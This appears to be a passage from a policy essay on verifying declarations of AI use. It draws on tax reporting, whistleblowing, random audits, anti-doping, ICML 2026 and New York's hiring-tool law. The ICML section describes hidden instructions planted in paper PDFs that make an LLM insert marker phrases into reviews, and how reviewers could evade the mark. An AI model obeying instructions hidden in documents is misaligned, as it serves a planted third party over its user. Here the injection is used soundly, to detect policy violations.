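US taxpayers misreported about 1% of wages in 2014–2016, but about 55% of income with little or no third-party reporting, such as the profits of one-person businesses, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by the GAO, the US government's audit office. Third-party records don't account for all of the difference.

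*The Federal Tax Gap* (McDermott, 2023) explains that American employers also withhold tax from wages, so workers have often paid before they file. The Danish data suggest that withholding matters less than third-party reporting. Where third parties reported the income, evasion was 0.2% with withholding and 2.1% without it. Workers also get a copy of what the employer reported, which prevents honest mistakes.

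Mistakes are common when people have no such copy. In the random audits that GAO analysed, about 65% of people with one-person businesses had reported too little of that income, but 7.5% had reported too much, by an average of about 3,500 dollars. Hardly anyone over-reports income on purpose, so the 55% includes confusion and carelessness as well as evasion, and the tax authority cannot separate them.

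The American estimates also include an adjustment for what auditors missed. If some auditors find that people hide 5% of a certain kind of income and others find 10%, the authority roughly assumes that the best auditors are right and raises the other results to match. For one-person businesses, the adjustment raised the estimate of unpaid tax from 34 billion dollars a year to 80 billion. GAO reports that officials don't know whether the adjusted figures are too high or too low. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but none of these complications seems large enough to explain a difference between 1% and 55%.

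### When the record covers only part of the story

Third-party records work less well when they cover only one side of a calculation and leave the other to the taxpayer. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) describes what happened when Ecuador's tax authority told firms that their reported revenue did not match its other information. Most firms did not respond. Those that did raised their reported revenue, and they matched the authority's estimate when they had been told it. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so the authority collected little more tax.

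The same thing happened in the United States after 2011, when the tax authority began to receive reports of small businesses' card sales. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) describes the overall effect as relatively small. Slemrod and colleagues expected the taxpayers most sensitive to the new reports to be those whose declared receipts equalled or slightly exceeded their reported card sales. About 30% of this group declared business income for the first time. An earlier version of the paper found that the reports raised declared receipts by up to 24%, but that taxpayers largely offset the increase by claiming more expenses, which no third party reported.

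In a declaration of AI use, the stated purpose is usually the part that goes unverified. Suppose an employer tells a consultant that she used a chatbot on 14 days in May and asks her to declare it. She can confirm the 14 days and write that she used it for grammar, when she had it draft a client's risk assessment. Her declaration would match the log and still be false. The employer would do better to ask what she used AI for before telling her what the log contains, and then check whether her answer is plausible. For instance, two hours of use and 80 pages of pasted text do not look like a grammar check.

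### Who keeps records of AI use

No single record of AI use is as complete as a wage statement. The table sets out the main ones.

| Who keeps the record | What it can show | What it misses | Cost of checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Account, time, model and amount of use, and sometimes the prompts | Other providers, models that people run themselves | Low for monthly totals, high if someone reads the prompts |
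| Cloud company | Computing power and hosted models that a customer paid for | What the customer did with them, computers the customer owns | Can expose trade secrets |
| Software vendor | Which AI features are switched on, and sometimes who used them | Text that people paste in from another tool | Low for settings, high for documents |
| Expense system | Subscriptions and who bought them | Free tools, subscriptions that people pay for themselves | Low, since the employer already checks expenses |
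| Workplace network | Which device contacted which AI service, when, and how much data it sent | Phones on mobile data, home connections, usually the content | High, because the same log covers private browsing |

The provider's log is the closest thing to a wage statement, but a tax authority receives wage statements automatically, while a provider normally shows its log only to the customer. An employer can therefore see usage data for the accounts it pays for, but not for employees' personal accounts. This is another reason to supply a good approved tool, because the employer can see usage data for any work that employees move to it from personal accounts.

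Journals and regulators usually have no contract with the provider. They can ask an author to export her chat history, but she may have a second account or have deleted the awkward conversations, which would make the export little better than another declaration. For stronger evidence, a journal could ask the author's university to confirm her usage under the university's licences, though that would miss her personal tools.

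Use of open-weight models is harder to trace. Their developers publish the files that make up the model, so anyone with a suitable computer can download it and run it without an account. There may be no provider log and, after the download, no network traffic. Software on the employer's laptops can look for the files, but it can't search an employee's home computer.

Hidden AI use resembles income from a foreign bank account before banks had to report it. McDermott cites research on American taxpayers who disclosed foreign accounts after a change in policy. Some had been randomly audited shortly before, and the audits had missed the offshore wealth of 93% of them. Even a trained auditor with legal powers may find very little without a record to start from.

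When AI features are built into other software, the record can instead contain too much. A word processor may suggest the end of a sentence unprompted, and a meeting tool may write a summary for everyone who attended. A log that counts these events can make the whole staff look like heavy AI users. The employer has to find out from the vendor which events a person started deliberately, and ignore the rest.

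A cloud company's bill can show that a customer rented thousands of AI chips in March, which is useful to a regulator who has heard nothing about a new model. But the bill doesn't show whether the chips were used to train a model, serve customers or run a model for staff. It also helps only if the cloud company is independent of the customer. Similarly, Kleven and colleagues' model assumes that the taxpayer and the third party do not collude. If a developer uses its own data centre, there is no cloud bill for the regulator to check.

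### What checking costs in privacy and trust

Chat logs reveal more about a person than wage statements do. An employer that reads prompts to find undeclared work use will also come across private conversations, such as the ones about health that some of Zhang and colleagues' respondents wanted to hide. The employer can avoid most of this intrusion by first checking only which account used which tool in which month, and reading the content only if a serious question remains. Someone other than the employee's manager should read it, and the employer should tell staff in advance when this may happen.

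Monitoring can also push people to use AI where they aren't monitored. Suppose an office has 100 hidden users, 60 of whom appear in the network log. After the employer announces that it will compare the log with declarations, only 20 undeclared users remain in it. If 30 of the other 40 have started to declare their use and ten have moved to their phones, the number of hidden users has fallen to 70. If ten have started to declare and 30 have moved to their phones, it has fallen only to 90, and the employer can see less of the hidden use than before. The log looks the same in both cases, but the employer could distinguish them by counting new declarations or by running an anonymous survey before and after the announcement.

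It makes sense to check declarations against the cheapest and least intrusive records first. Expense claims and licence counts raise few objections and may be enough for routine office work. Network logs are easier to justify where staff handle patient files or other data that could do lasting harm if leaked.

### Matching a declaration with a record

A log might contain thousands of requests, while a declaration might be one line about a project. To compare them, the employer has to convert both to the same unit, such as one person using one tool in one month. It also has to allow for delays between use and declaration. If the rule asks for a declaration at the end of a project, someone who uses a chatbot in April and declares it when the project ends in June has done nothing wrong.

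The employer then removes records of anything employees did not have to declare, including visits to a chatbot's web page where no prompt was entered, features that start automatically, and exempt uses such as spelling checks. Next, it links accounts to people, which is difficult because teams share logins, assistants work from their managers' accounts, and some employees have two accounts.

Suppose the raw log names 400 employees, 300 employees have filed declarations, and 150 people are on both lists. The other 250 in the log look like hidden users. Cleaning the log removes 60 of them. The employer writes to the remaining 190, naming the tool and the period, and asks what they used it for. The message offers ordinary explanations to choose from, including "someone else used my account" and "I didn't think this counted". Of the 190, 50 turn out to have had nothing to declare, 110 file the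 missing declaration, and 30 either dispute the record or don't answer.

If the employer had penalised all 250 at the start, it would have wrongly accused at least 110 people, or 44%. It would also have punished the 110 who were willing to declare once someone asked. The employer loses little by treating a late but honest answer as a correction the first time, but it loses more if the same person needs a reminder every month.

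A person should review the last 30 cases. The employee should see the record, have a chance to explain it, and be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Failing to reply should have a modest consequence, such as suspension of the account until the employee responds. Otherwise employees may ignore the inquiry, as most firms did with the Ecuadorian authority. If nothing else supports a disputed log entry, the employer should correct the record and close the case, because the entry alone is not proof of misconduct.

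The 150 people who declared use that is not in the log may have used a phone or a tool that the log does not cover, so their declarations also help to find gaps in it. If an employer treats these people as suspects, they will learn to declare only use that the employer already knows about.

An employer can avoid many mismatches by filling in part of the form, as the Danish agency does. An employee might receive a monthly list of the approved tools she used, correct any errors, and add her purpose and any tools it missed. Even without such a form, an overseer can often fix obvious discrepancies and avoid a full investigation. GAO argues that correcting American tax returns using outside data would burden people less than audits and could help those who claim too little, but that the power to make such corrections needs safeguards.

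Pre-filling the form gives the employee a number to match, as in Ecuador, so it is best kept to facts that the log settles, such as which account she used and when. Questions about purpose and about tools outside the log should be left blank for her to answer.

### Informants

A colleague may know about hidden AI use even when it leaves no record that the overseer can reach. Anti-doping organisations have opened some of their biggest cases on evidence from insiders. In 2003 Trevor Graham, a sprint coach, anonymously sent the US Anti-Doping Agency a syringe containing a steroid that existing tests could not detect. A laboratory identified the steroid and developed a test for it, and several athletes tested positive. The agency later banned Graham for life for his own part in doping, but the laboratory could check what was in the syringe without having to trust him.

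The cyclist Lance Armstrong passed drug tests for years. The U.S. Anti-Doping Agency's 2012 case against him relied on sworn testimony from 26 people, including 11 former teammates, and on payment records, emails and laboratory data. In Russia, Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for the national anti-doping agency, began contacting the World Anti-Doping Agency in 2010. The scandal did not break until December 2014, when German television broadcast his account and secret recordings made by his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova. In both cases, the informants had something that others could check. Stepanov's long wait also shows that a tip is of little use if nobody has the power or staff to investigate it.

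Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined what motivates people to blow the whistle. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. For each case, they recorded details such as the whistleblower's job, motives and treatment. Where they could not establish a fact, they gave a range.

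At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, mostly as mid-level employees or executives. Half first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. At least 87% had a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. When an informant has a grudge, there is good reason to look for a record that supports the tip, although the grudge doesn't make the tip false.

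Organisations retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers, and 20–30% were unfairly dismissed. At least 43% had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Beri and Baker recommend a ban on retaliation, preferably one that the authorities enforce without waiting for a complaint, and witness protection where there are threats of violence.

Money was a motive in 27% of cases. That may understate how often money could motivate people, because only four of the 30 people used a procedure that could have paid them. The researchers recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10–30%, and the researchers suggest a larger share for AI unless fines are very high, because the whistleblower may be giving up an unusually lucrative career. The reward has to stay below the fine, or an employee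 and a company could break the rule together, collect the reward and split the profit.

Offering informants a share of the fine gives them an incentive only when the fine is large. Suppose an engineer would lose 500,000 dollars in earnings by reporting her employer, her tip has a 25% chance of leading to a fine, and she would receive 20% of it. The fine has to exceed 10 million dollars before her expected reward covers her loss. For smaller breaches, reducing her loss through protection and anonymity would probably help more.

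Four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two were later identified. Beri and Baker attribute the low figure mainly to how they found their cases, since people who stay anonymous rarely become famous, so they still recommend anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. In a small AI company, however, removing a name may offer little protection. If only six people knew about an undeclared model, their employer may work out who reported it from the details alone.

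The sample also includes only people who reported and succeeded, so it cannot show whether rewards or protection lead people to speak up. Beri and Baker looked for information on colleagues who kept quiet, but found too little to publish. The retaliation rate may be too high for whistleblowers in general, since those whose employers never identified them are less likely to be on a public list. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the 13% would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 31%.

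The case for rewards therefore rests more on other evidence that Beri and Baker cite. A review of experiments found that payment makes people more likely to report wrongdoing, though results conflict on whether it weakens their moral motives. The SEC's programme also has a strong record, with more than four billion dollars in penalties between 2010 and 2023, though some of those cases might have come to light anyway. But the programme has to sort through a lot of tips. In the 2024 financial year it received about 25,000 and paid 47 whistleblowers. An office that can't tell which tips are useful will lose whistleblowers' trust.

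Informants are most useful for serious concealment that several people know about, such as a developer running a model it has not disclosed to its regulator. They are much less useful for catching an employee who pastes a memo into a chatbot at home, because usually nobody else sees it. Paying staff to report colleagues' undeclared use of AI in emails would also damage trust more than the emails do. For everyday use, an employer can offer a confidential contact for concerns about sensitive data or pressure from a manager, and rely on declarations and routine records for the rest.

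## Auditing at random and by suspicion

In a targeted audit, an overseer checks the people that records and tips point to. This usually finds more hidden use per check than a random audit, but the overseer learns nothing about the cases that raised no suspicion. A random audit covers those cases too, so the overseer can use it to estimate total hidden use and to deter people who know how to avoid suspicion.

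Suppose a consulting firm produces 1,000 reports a year, and 120 of them involved AI use that the author should have declared but didn't. The firm picks 100 reports at random, checks their drafts and logs, and finds undeclared AI use in 12. It estimates a rate of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 20%. Finding the same rate in 400 reports would narrow the interval to about 9 to 16%. If the firm found nothing in 100 random checks, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

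Suppose the firm instead checks the 100 reports that look most suspicious and finds 40 undeclared uses. That is more than three times as many for the same work, but a manager who took 40% as the rate for the whole firm would expect 400 cases instead of 120. The manager also can't tell how many cases remain in the other 900 reports. There are 80, but the audit would have found the same 40 if there were none or 300.

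The two kinds of audit also deter different people. If the firm checks 10% of reports at random and each check finds half of the hidden use, everyone's detection probability is 5%. The analyst in the earlier example would then declare, because the probability is above 4%. If the firm checks only reports that staff finished unusually fast, the probability may be 30% for someone who hands in a chatbot's draft the same afternoon, and zero for someone who waits a week.

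Most overseers should probably audit both at random and by suspicion, with most checks going to suspicious cases and a fixed share to cases chosen at random. They can also check risky groups more heavily and still get a valid estimate of the overall rate if they weight each group's result by its size. Suppose 100 employees handle patient data and 900 don't, and the employer checks 50 from each group at random. It finds hidden AI use by ten people in the first group (20%) and three in the second (6%). The first group is a tenth of the staff, so the overall estimate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 6%, or 7.4%. Combining the samples without weighting would give 13%, which is too high because the first group makes up half the sample.

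### How often an accusation is right

These examples assume that a check never accuses an innocent person. With AI use it often can. Let π be the share of people with hidden use, s the chance that a test catches a guilty person, and f the false positive rate, which is the chance that it flags an innocent one. The share of accusations that are correct is

πs/(πs + (1 − π)f).

If 50 of 1,000 employees (5%) hide their AI use, a test that catches 80% of hidden users flags 40 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10 of the other 950 employees, so about 81% of accusations are correct. With a false positive rate of 5%, it flags about 48 of the others, and only about 46% of accusations are correct.

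| Share with hidden use | Correct accusations, 1% false positives | Correct accusations, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in a random audit of all staff | 81% | 46% |
| 30%, as in a targeted audit | 97% | 87% |

The same test is much more trustworthy in a targeted audit because more of the people it examines are guilty. (This holds only if the suspicion and the test rest on different evidence. If both rest on the style of someone's prose, the test mostly repeats the suspicion.)

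A test that is too unreliable to accuse anyone can still be good enough to estimate how many people are guilty. With 5% false positives, the test flags 8.75% of the staff in this example. An employer who knows both error rates can calculate the true share by subtracting f and dividing by s − f, which gives (8.75 − 5)/75, or 5%, without deciding which of the flagged people are guilty. But the result is sensitive to errors in the assumed false positive rate. If the rate is really 3% and the employer believes it is 5%, the estimate is about 2.5%.

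An average false positive rate can also hide a lot of unfairness. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, point out that a reviewer who naturally writes like an LLM will keep setting off a detector that judges style. A rate of 1% could mean that everyone has a 1% chance of being falsely accused in each audit, or that the same ten people in a firm of 1,000 are falsely accused every time. Running the detector again wouldn't clear those ten. Many people have also changed how they write since they began to read and edit chatbot text, so a detector calibrated on older writing may have a higher error rate than its maker measured.

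The expected number of false accusations also grows with the number of tests. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, a conference that tests 10,000 honest reviews should expect about ten false accusations. Rao and colleagues therefore control the chance of even one false accusation in the whole batch, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate.

### Who is on the list

An auditor draws cases from a list, known as the sampling frame, and can't find anything that isn't on it. Suppose an employer audits a random sample of the 300 staff who have a licence for the approved chatbot, and finds that 5% of them hide some of their use. Among the 700 staff without a licence, who can use only private accounts, the rate is 20%. The true rate for the whole staff is 15.5%, but the employer's estimate will stay near 5% however many licence holders it audits.

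Drawing names from the payroll solves most of this problem, although it leaves out contractors. The worst list to sample from is one of people who have declared AI use, because auditing it can only reveal incomplete declarations. Journals and conferences are better placed than employers because they have a complete list of the papers and reviews they received.

### What random tax audits missed

Tax authorities have the longest experience with random audits. The US tax authority, the IRS, audits a random sample of individual tax returns through its National Research Program. It samples top earners more heavily and weights the results to correct for this. The IRS uses the findings to estimate unpaid tax and to decide which other returns to audit.

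The programme is slow. According to GAO, the IRS published its estimate for 2014–2016 in October 2022, six years after the last of those tax years. An employer who waited six years for a figure on AI use would learn about tools no longer in use, so a small random audit every quarter is probably more useful than an occasional large one. The IRS estimate also depends heavily on the adjustment for what auditors failed to find, which raised the estimate of tax that individuals avoided by under-reporting from 145 billion dollars a year to 278 billion.

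Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, examined 105,167 of the programme's audits from tax years 2006 to 2013. Across most of the income distribution, auditors found that people had failed to report 4 to 5% of their true income. In the top 0.01%, the figure was below 1%, which, taken at face value, would mean that the richest Americans were the most honest.

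Other evidence suggests instead that the random audits missed evasion by the very rich. The audits missed nearly all offshore evasion, and the very rich were heavily over-represented among taxpayers who disclosed hidden offshore assets during enforcement campaigns between 2009 and 2012. Auditors also usually didn't examine private businesses whose profits count as their owners' income, especially complex ones. Up to half of taxable income at the very top comes from such businesses. When the IRS ran a small random audit of one common type, it found that about 20% of net business income was unreported, five times as much as the individual audits had detected.

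In the original data, the top 1% accounted for 11.4% of unreported income. Guyton and colleagues estimate that including the evasion the audits missed adds between 9 and 33 percentage points to that share. The range is wide because it depends on assumptions about how much evasion remained hidden. The same correction raises total unreported income by only 11 to 29%, so the audits gave a tolerable estimate of the total but badly understated the top 1%'s share.

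Guyton and colleagues blame the audit procedures of the time, not random selection. A random sample gives auditors the right mix of people, but they still have to look in the right places. An employer who picks staff by lottery and then searches only their office laptops will find those who paste text into a chatbot at their desks, but will miss those who use a second device and wrongly conclude that they are honest.

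More auditing can make hidden AI use harder to detect. Guyton and colleagues extend the standard model of tax evasion by letting people pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely. Suppose that the penalty for hidden AI use is 5,000 dollars, that every audit detects use on an office laptop, and that only one audit in ten detects use on a private phone. Switching to the phone costs an employee the equivalent of 200 dollars in money and inconvenience, and declaring her use would cost her 400. If the employer audits 2% of staff, using the laptop costs her 100 dollars on average and using the phone would cost 210, so she stays with the laptop. If the employer audits 10%, the laptop costs her 500 dollars on average and the phone 250, so she switches. The employer now audits five times as many people, but the employee's chance of being caught has fallen from 2% to 1%.

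To find more evasion per audit, the IRS has been piloting AI models that choose which returns the research programme audits. GAO's main complaint was that the IRS had not finished documenting the models. If such models learn from past audits, they may also favour the kinds of evasion that past auditors knew how to find. Choosing some returns purely at random helps protect against this, as long as someone examines them thoroughly.

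### Three methods from anti-doping

Anti-doping organisations have had to audit people who prepare for the check, so they mainly test without notice. Leading athletes have to say where they will be for one hour of every day, and a tester may turn up during that hour. Three missed tests or failures to provide this information within 12 months count as a violation, so athletes can't avoid testing by being hard to find.

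An employer can apply the same idea without following anyone around. It could pick finished projects at random and ask for the drafts, version history and chat records the same day, before anyone has time to tidy them up. Staff need to know in advance which records to keep. Otherwise, a missing draft may mean only that someone cleaned out a folder, and the employer shouldn't treat it as proof of hidden use.

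Anti-doping organisations can also store samples for up to ten years and retest them when methods improve. Retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics caught more than 100 athletes, including many who had received their medals years earlier. If a first test has a 5% chance of catching an athlete who doped, and a retest has a 30% chance of catching one the first test missed, the overall chance of detection is about 34%.

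Drafts, code histories and logs are the records worth storing to check for AI use. The finished text is less useful, because even a better detector may find no trace of AI in it. But old chat records contain private information and are a target for thieves, so the employer should set a date for deleting them.

The Athlete Biological Passport, which WADA introduced in 2009, looks for unusual changes in an athlete's blood rather than for banned substances. Testers take repeated blood samples and record values such as haemoglobin concentration and the share of young red blood cells. A statistical model predicts the range where the athlete's next values should fall. It starts from what is normal for similar people and relies more on the athlete's own history as samples accumulate. If a value falls outside the range, experts review the profile, and the athlete can offer an explanation other than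 doping, such as illness or training at altitude.

A similar check on AI use would compare people's work with their own past work. It would flag a consultant who has written three to five reports a month for years and suddenly writes eleven. The check is fairer than an ordinary style detector to people who have always written like a chatbot, because their style hasn't changed. But a new colleague, a good editor or a simpler set of clients can also change someone's work, and a person who was already using AI when the records began will show no change. The check is therefore a reasonable way to choose whom to ask about AI use, but a poor basis for a penalty.

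### ICML 2026: marked papers and 497 rejections

In 2026, ICML ran what may be the clearest test so far of auditing a ban on AI. It assigned Policy A, which banned LLMs in reviewing, only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either Policy A or the more permissive Policy B, so nobody who strongly preferred to use an LLM was barred from using one.

The organisers put a hidden instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper. An LLM that read the file and followed the instruction would include two particular phrases in its review. Agarwal and colleagues report that 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers were violations. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of each one's reviews were violations.

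The heaviest penalty applied to reciprocal reviewers, who are authors that review other people's papers in return for submitting their own. If a paper's reciprocal reviewer had broken Policy A, the ICML organisers rejected the paper without further review. They rejected 497 papers this way, about 2% of all submissions.

The evidence against these reviewers is much stronger than a style detector's. The organisers drew two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair being drawn was less than one in ten billion. An honest reviewer is therefore very unlikely to use both by accident, even among tens of thousands of reviews. It also makes no difference whether a reviewer naturally writes like a chatbot, because the organisers chose the phrases at random. They adapted their method from Rao and colleagues, who had no false positives in tests on more than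 ten thousand reviews.

A person then inspected every flagged review, mainly to exclude reviewers who had noticed the mark and were only mentioning it. This check was necessary because someone who reports a hidden instruction may be reading more carefully than most. But the check couldn't show how much the LLM had contributed. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, so a reviewer who read the paper closely and had an LLM write up the result was treated the same as one who never opened the paper.

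The rate of violations among Policy A reviews is harder to estimate, because the organisers' account doesn't give the total number of those reviews. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, which implies a total of roughly 80,000. If half of all reviews came under Policy A, the organisers caught violations in about 2% of Policy A reviews, and if a tenth did, in about 10%. A rate of 2% would suggest that nearly everyone kept the promise, while 10% would suggest a serious problem.

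The count also over-represents careless users. In the organisers' tests before the deadline, most LLMs followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but the method was likely to catch only reviewers who gave the marked file to an LLM and copied out its answer. Reviewers who rewrote the answer could escape detection, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole reviewing period.

The number of flagged reviews per reviewer suggests that the mark missed some LLM-written reviews. About 90% of the 506 reviewers had half or fewer of their reviews flagged. If a reviewer had an LLM write all of five reviews, and the mark worked 80% of the time, the chance of catching two or fewer would be only about 6%. So either most of the reviewers used an LLM for only some of their reviews, or they handled some of the files in a way that defeated the mark. The data can't separate these explanations,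 but the count of 795 is best read as a minimum.

### Should co-authors pay?

Rejecting a paper punishes everyone who wrote it, including people who had nothing to do with the review. But ICML's policy had warned that a violation could lead to the rejection of the reviewer's own submissions. Rejection is also one of the few penalties a conference can impose that a reviewer will mind, since removing them from the pool mostly spares them work. Co-authors who know the risk also have a reason to choose a reliable colleague as their reciprocal reviewer.

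Co-authors had little chance to prevent the breach, however. Under ICML's rules, the system showed a reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer. Unless the reviewer told them, co-authors could not know that the ban applied, let alone see the reviews. The loss also affects co-authors unequally, since a doctoral student may lose a year's work on a paper that is only one of a professor's eight submissions.

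The penalty seems defensible for reviewers who had freely accepted the rule, but the conference could make it fairer to the others. It could tell every author which policy their reciprocal reviewer must follow and have them accept the risk when they submit. It could also let innocent co-authors resubmit the paper quickly elsewhere with a note that the rejection had nothing to do with its content. The organisers also list other problems, including that area chairs had to find new reviewers and that rejected authors might stop responding as reviewers.

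ICLR took a more cautious approach in the same year. It planned to use AI detectors only to pick out papers and reviews for closer inspection, and to penalise someone only if the people in charge of a group of papers found concrete evidence, such as references that don't exist. This suits a test with many false positives, because a flag alone doesn't lead to a penalty. But invented references are evidence of careless work, so an author who uses an LLM extensively, checks every reference and discloses nothing will probably pass.

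### Waiting for complaints in New York

Some overseers hardly choose cases and instead wait for complaints. New York City has done this with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law requires employers who use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote to get an independent test of the tool for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

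*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers for these documents. They found bias reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool largely determines the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. A missing report could mean that the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. The paper's title refers to this situation, in which outsiders can't tell how many employers are failing to comply.

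Job applicants can't tell either, so complaints are a poor source of cases here. Someone who gets a rejection email doesn't know whether software ranked the application, let alone how much weight the employer gave the ranking. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received very few complaints, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

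People who did try to complain might not have reached the department. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement up to June 2025. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

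The department reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the bias test and the independence of the tester. Some companies may account for several of these, so fewer than 17 companies may have been involved. Still, the difference shows how much an audit's result can depend on who carries it out. The department had not followed its own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

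The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. The 32 came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published bias reports. An employer that used a hiring tool but published no report could not be on the list, so even a perfect review of the 32 could have found flawed reports but not missing ones.

The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But it had few complaints, a faulty hotline and a list of employers who had already published, so it was unlikely to see such evidence even if violations were common. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The recommendations it declined included finding out why so few people complain and setting up a process to look for violations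 without a complaint.

Sources disagree about whether the law lets the department investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* states that it does not, while Timko and Schmidt report the comptroller's finding that it does, but that the department rarely uses this power. The review of the 32 companies shows that the department could at least examine what employers publish. The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a research division, who has made algorithmic decision-making one of several priorities.

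Unlike complaints, a random audit could distinguish employers who have nothing to publish from those who are hiding something, at least among the employers it samples. The department would draw, say, 200 names from a register of all sizeable employers in the city, ask each what software it uses in hiring, and have some of them demonstrate it. The department would need a legal right to an answer, because employers have good reason not to volunteer one. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for a year of silence at $547,500, and notes that a discrimination case based on a published report could cost much more.

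### Whether to announce the audit rate

An overseer who audits at random has to decide whether to disclose how often they audit. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse this choice for a related problem in *Governing AI Forgetting*. People can ask a company to delete their personal data, but a model trained on the data may still reflect it. Removing that influence, which is called machine unlearning, makes the model somewhat worse. The company is therefore tempted to do it halfheartedly, and an auditor can detect this only by running statistical tests.

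In the model, the company chooses ε, a measure of how much influence the deleted data may still have, so a higher ε means weaker compliance. The auditor chooses m, the number of inspections. In the simplest version, the chance of detecting a violation is

1 − e^(−mε).

With four inspections, the chance of detecting a breach is about 86% if ε, the size of the breach, is 0.5, but only 33% if ε is 0.1, because slight breaches are harder to see. A company that fails any inspection pays a fine and has to do the unlearning properly. The auditor cares about both compliance and the money from fines minus the cost of inspections.

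If the auditor keeps m secret, changing it can't influence what the company does, so she picks the number that brings in the most money after costs. If she announces m first, she can take the company's reaction into account. Lin and colleagues prove that announcing always leaves her better off overall. The basic reason is that she could always announce the number she would have chosen in secret and get the same response, so announcing can't hurt her, and usually a different number does better.

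An auditor can gain from announcing how many inspections she will carry out even if compliance falls. If she puts enough weight on money, she announces fewer inspections than she would have carried out in secret, and the company complies less. She saves on inspections and collects more in fines from the extra violations. An auditor who cares mainly about compliance has no such reason to cut inspections. A regulator that keeps the fines it collects should therefore not decide alone how often it audits.

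The model also shows why the number of audits is a poor measure of how strict an overseer is. With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per inspection, the auditor's best secret choice is about 4.6 inspections if ε is 0.5, and these detect 90% of violations on average. If the company becomes more careless and ε rises to 1, she needs only 3 inspections to detect an average of 95%. The same might be true of hidden AI use, since staff who paste in whole chatbot answers are easier to catch than staff who rewrite them.

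The result depends on the strong assumption that the company knows the auditor's aims and costs, and so can work out even a secret audit rate correctly. Real employees often guess wrong. If staff think their employer checks 10% of reports and it checks 4%, announcing the true rate would weaken deterrence, at least until they would have discovered it themselves. If they think it checks 1%, announcing 4% would strengthen deterrence. An anonymous survey asking staff to guess the rate would show which case applies. The Danish letters about tax audits suggest that the stated probability matters, but not very much.

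An employer can announce its audit rate without saying which projects it will check or when. It might tell staff, for example, that it checks at least 5% of all projects at random and makes further checks wherever something looks wrong. It should not publish what counts as looking wrong, because people would then avoid those signs. At the end of the year it can report how many projects it checked and what it found, so that staff have a reason to believe the rate it announces for the next year.

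## Amnesties for past undeclared use

When an employer announces new checks, staff with nothing to hide can start declaring their AI use. The choice is harder for people who have hidden theirs for two years, because an honest declaration now invites questions about their past use.

Suppose the analyst's employer has cut what she loses by declaring her AI use to 60 dollars, while hiding it costs her 100 dollars on average (a 2% chance of a 5,000-dollar fine). With a clean record, she would declare. But if declaring gives her employer a 40% chance of discovering her past use, it costs her 60 + 40% × 5,000, or 2,060 dollars on average, so she keeps hiding. A higher fine makes this worse. If the fine were 20,000 dollars, hiding would cost her 400 dollars on average and declaring would cost 8,060. An amnesty that waives the fine for past use brings the cost of declaring back to 60 dollars.

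Leonard and Zeckhauser note in *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy* that amnesties also recover things that would otherwise stay lost, such as library books. For an overseer of AI, an amnesty could recover facts about past use, such as which customer files went into which chatbot.

### Setting the terms

From March to October 2009, the IRS offered reduced penalties to Americans who had hidden money in foreign bank accounts. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2018) describes the terms, which cover most of the choices an employer or journal offering an amnesty for undeclared AI use would also have to make.

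The IRS excluded people it was already investigating from its programme. Others had paid all their tax but hadn't known they had to report the account. The IRS told them to file the missing form and stay out of the programme, where they would have owed a penalty. An employer similarly needs a simple way for staff who never knew the rule to correct the record, or it will treat them as if they had knowingly broken it.

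The next choice is which uses and dates to cover. The IRS required corrected returns for six years. The last date covered matters more, because people who know an amnesty is coming can break the rules in the meantime. For example, a firm expecting a tax amnesty can keep the tax it owes as an interest-free loan and pay during the amnesty. Some US states prevent this by excluding recent tax debts.

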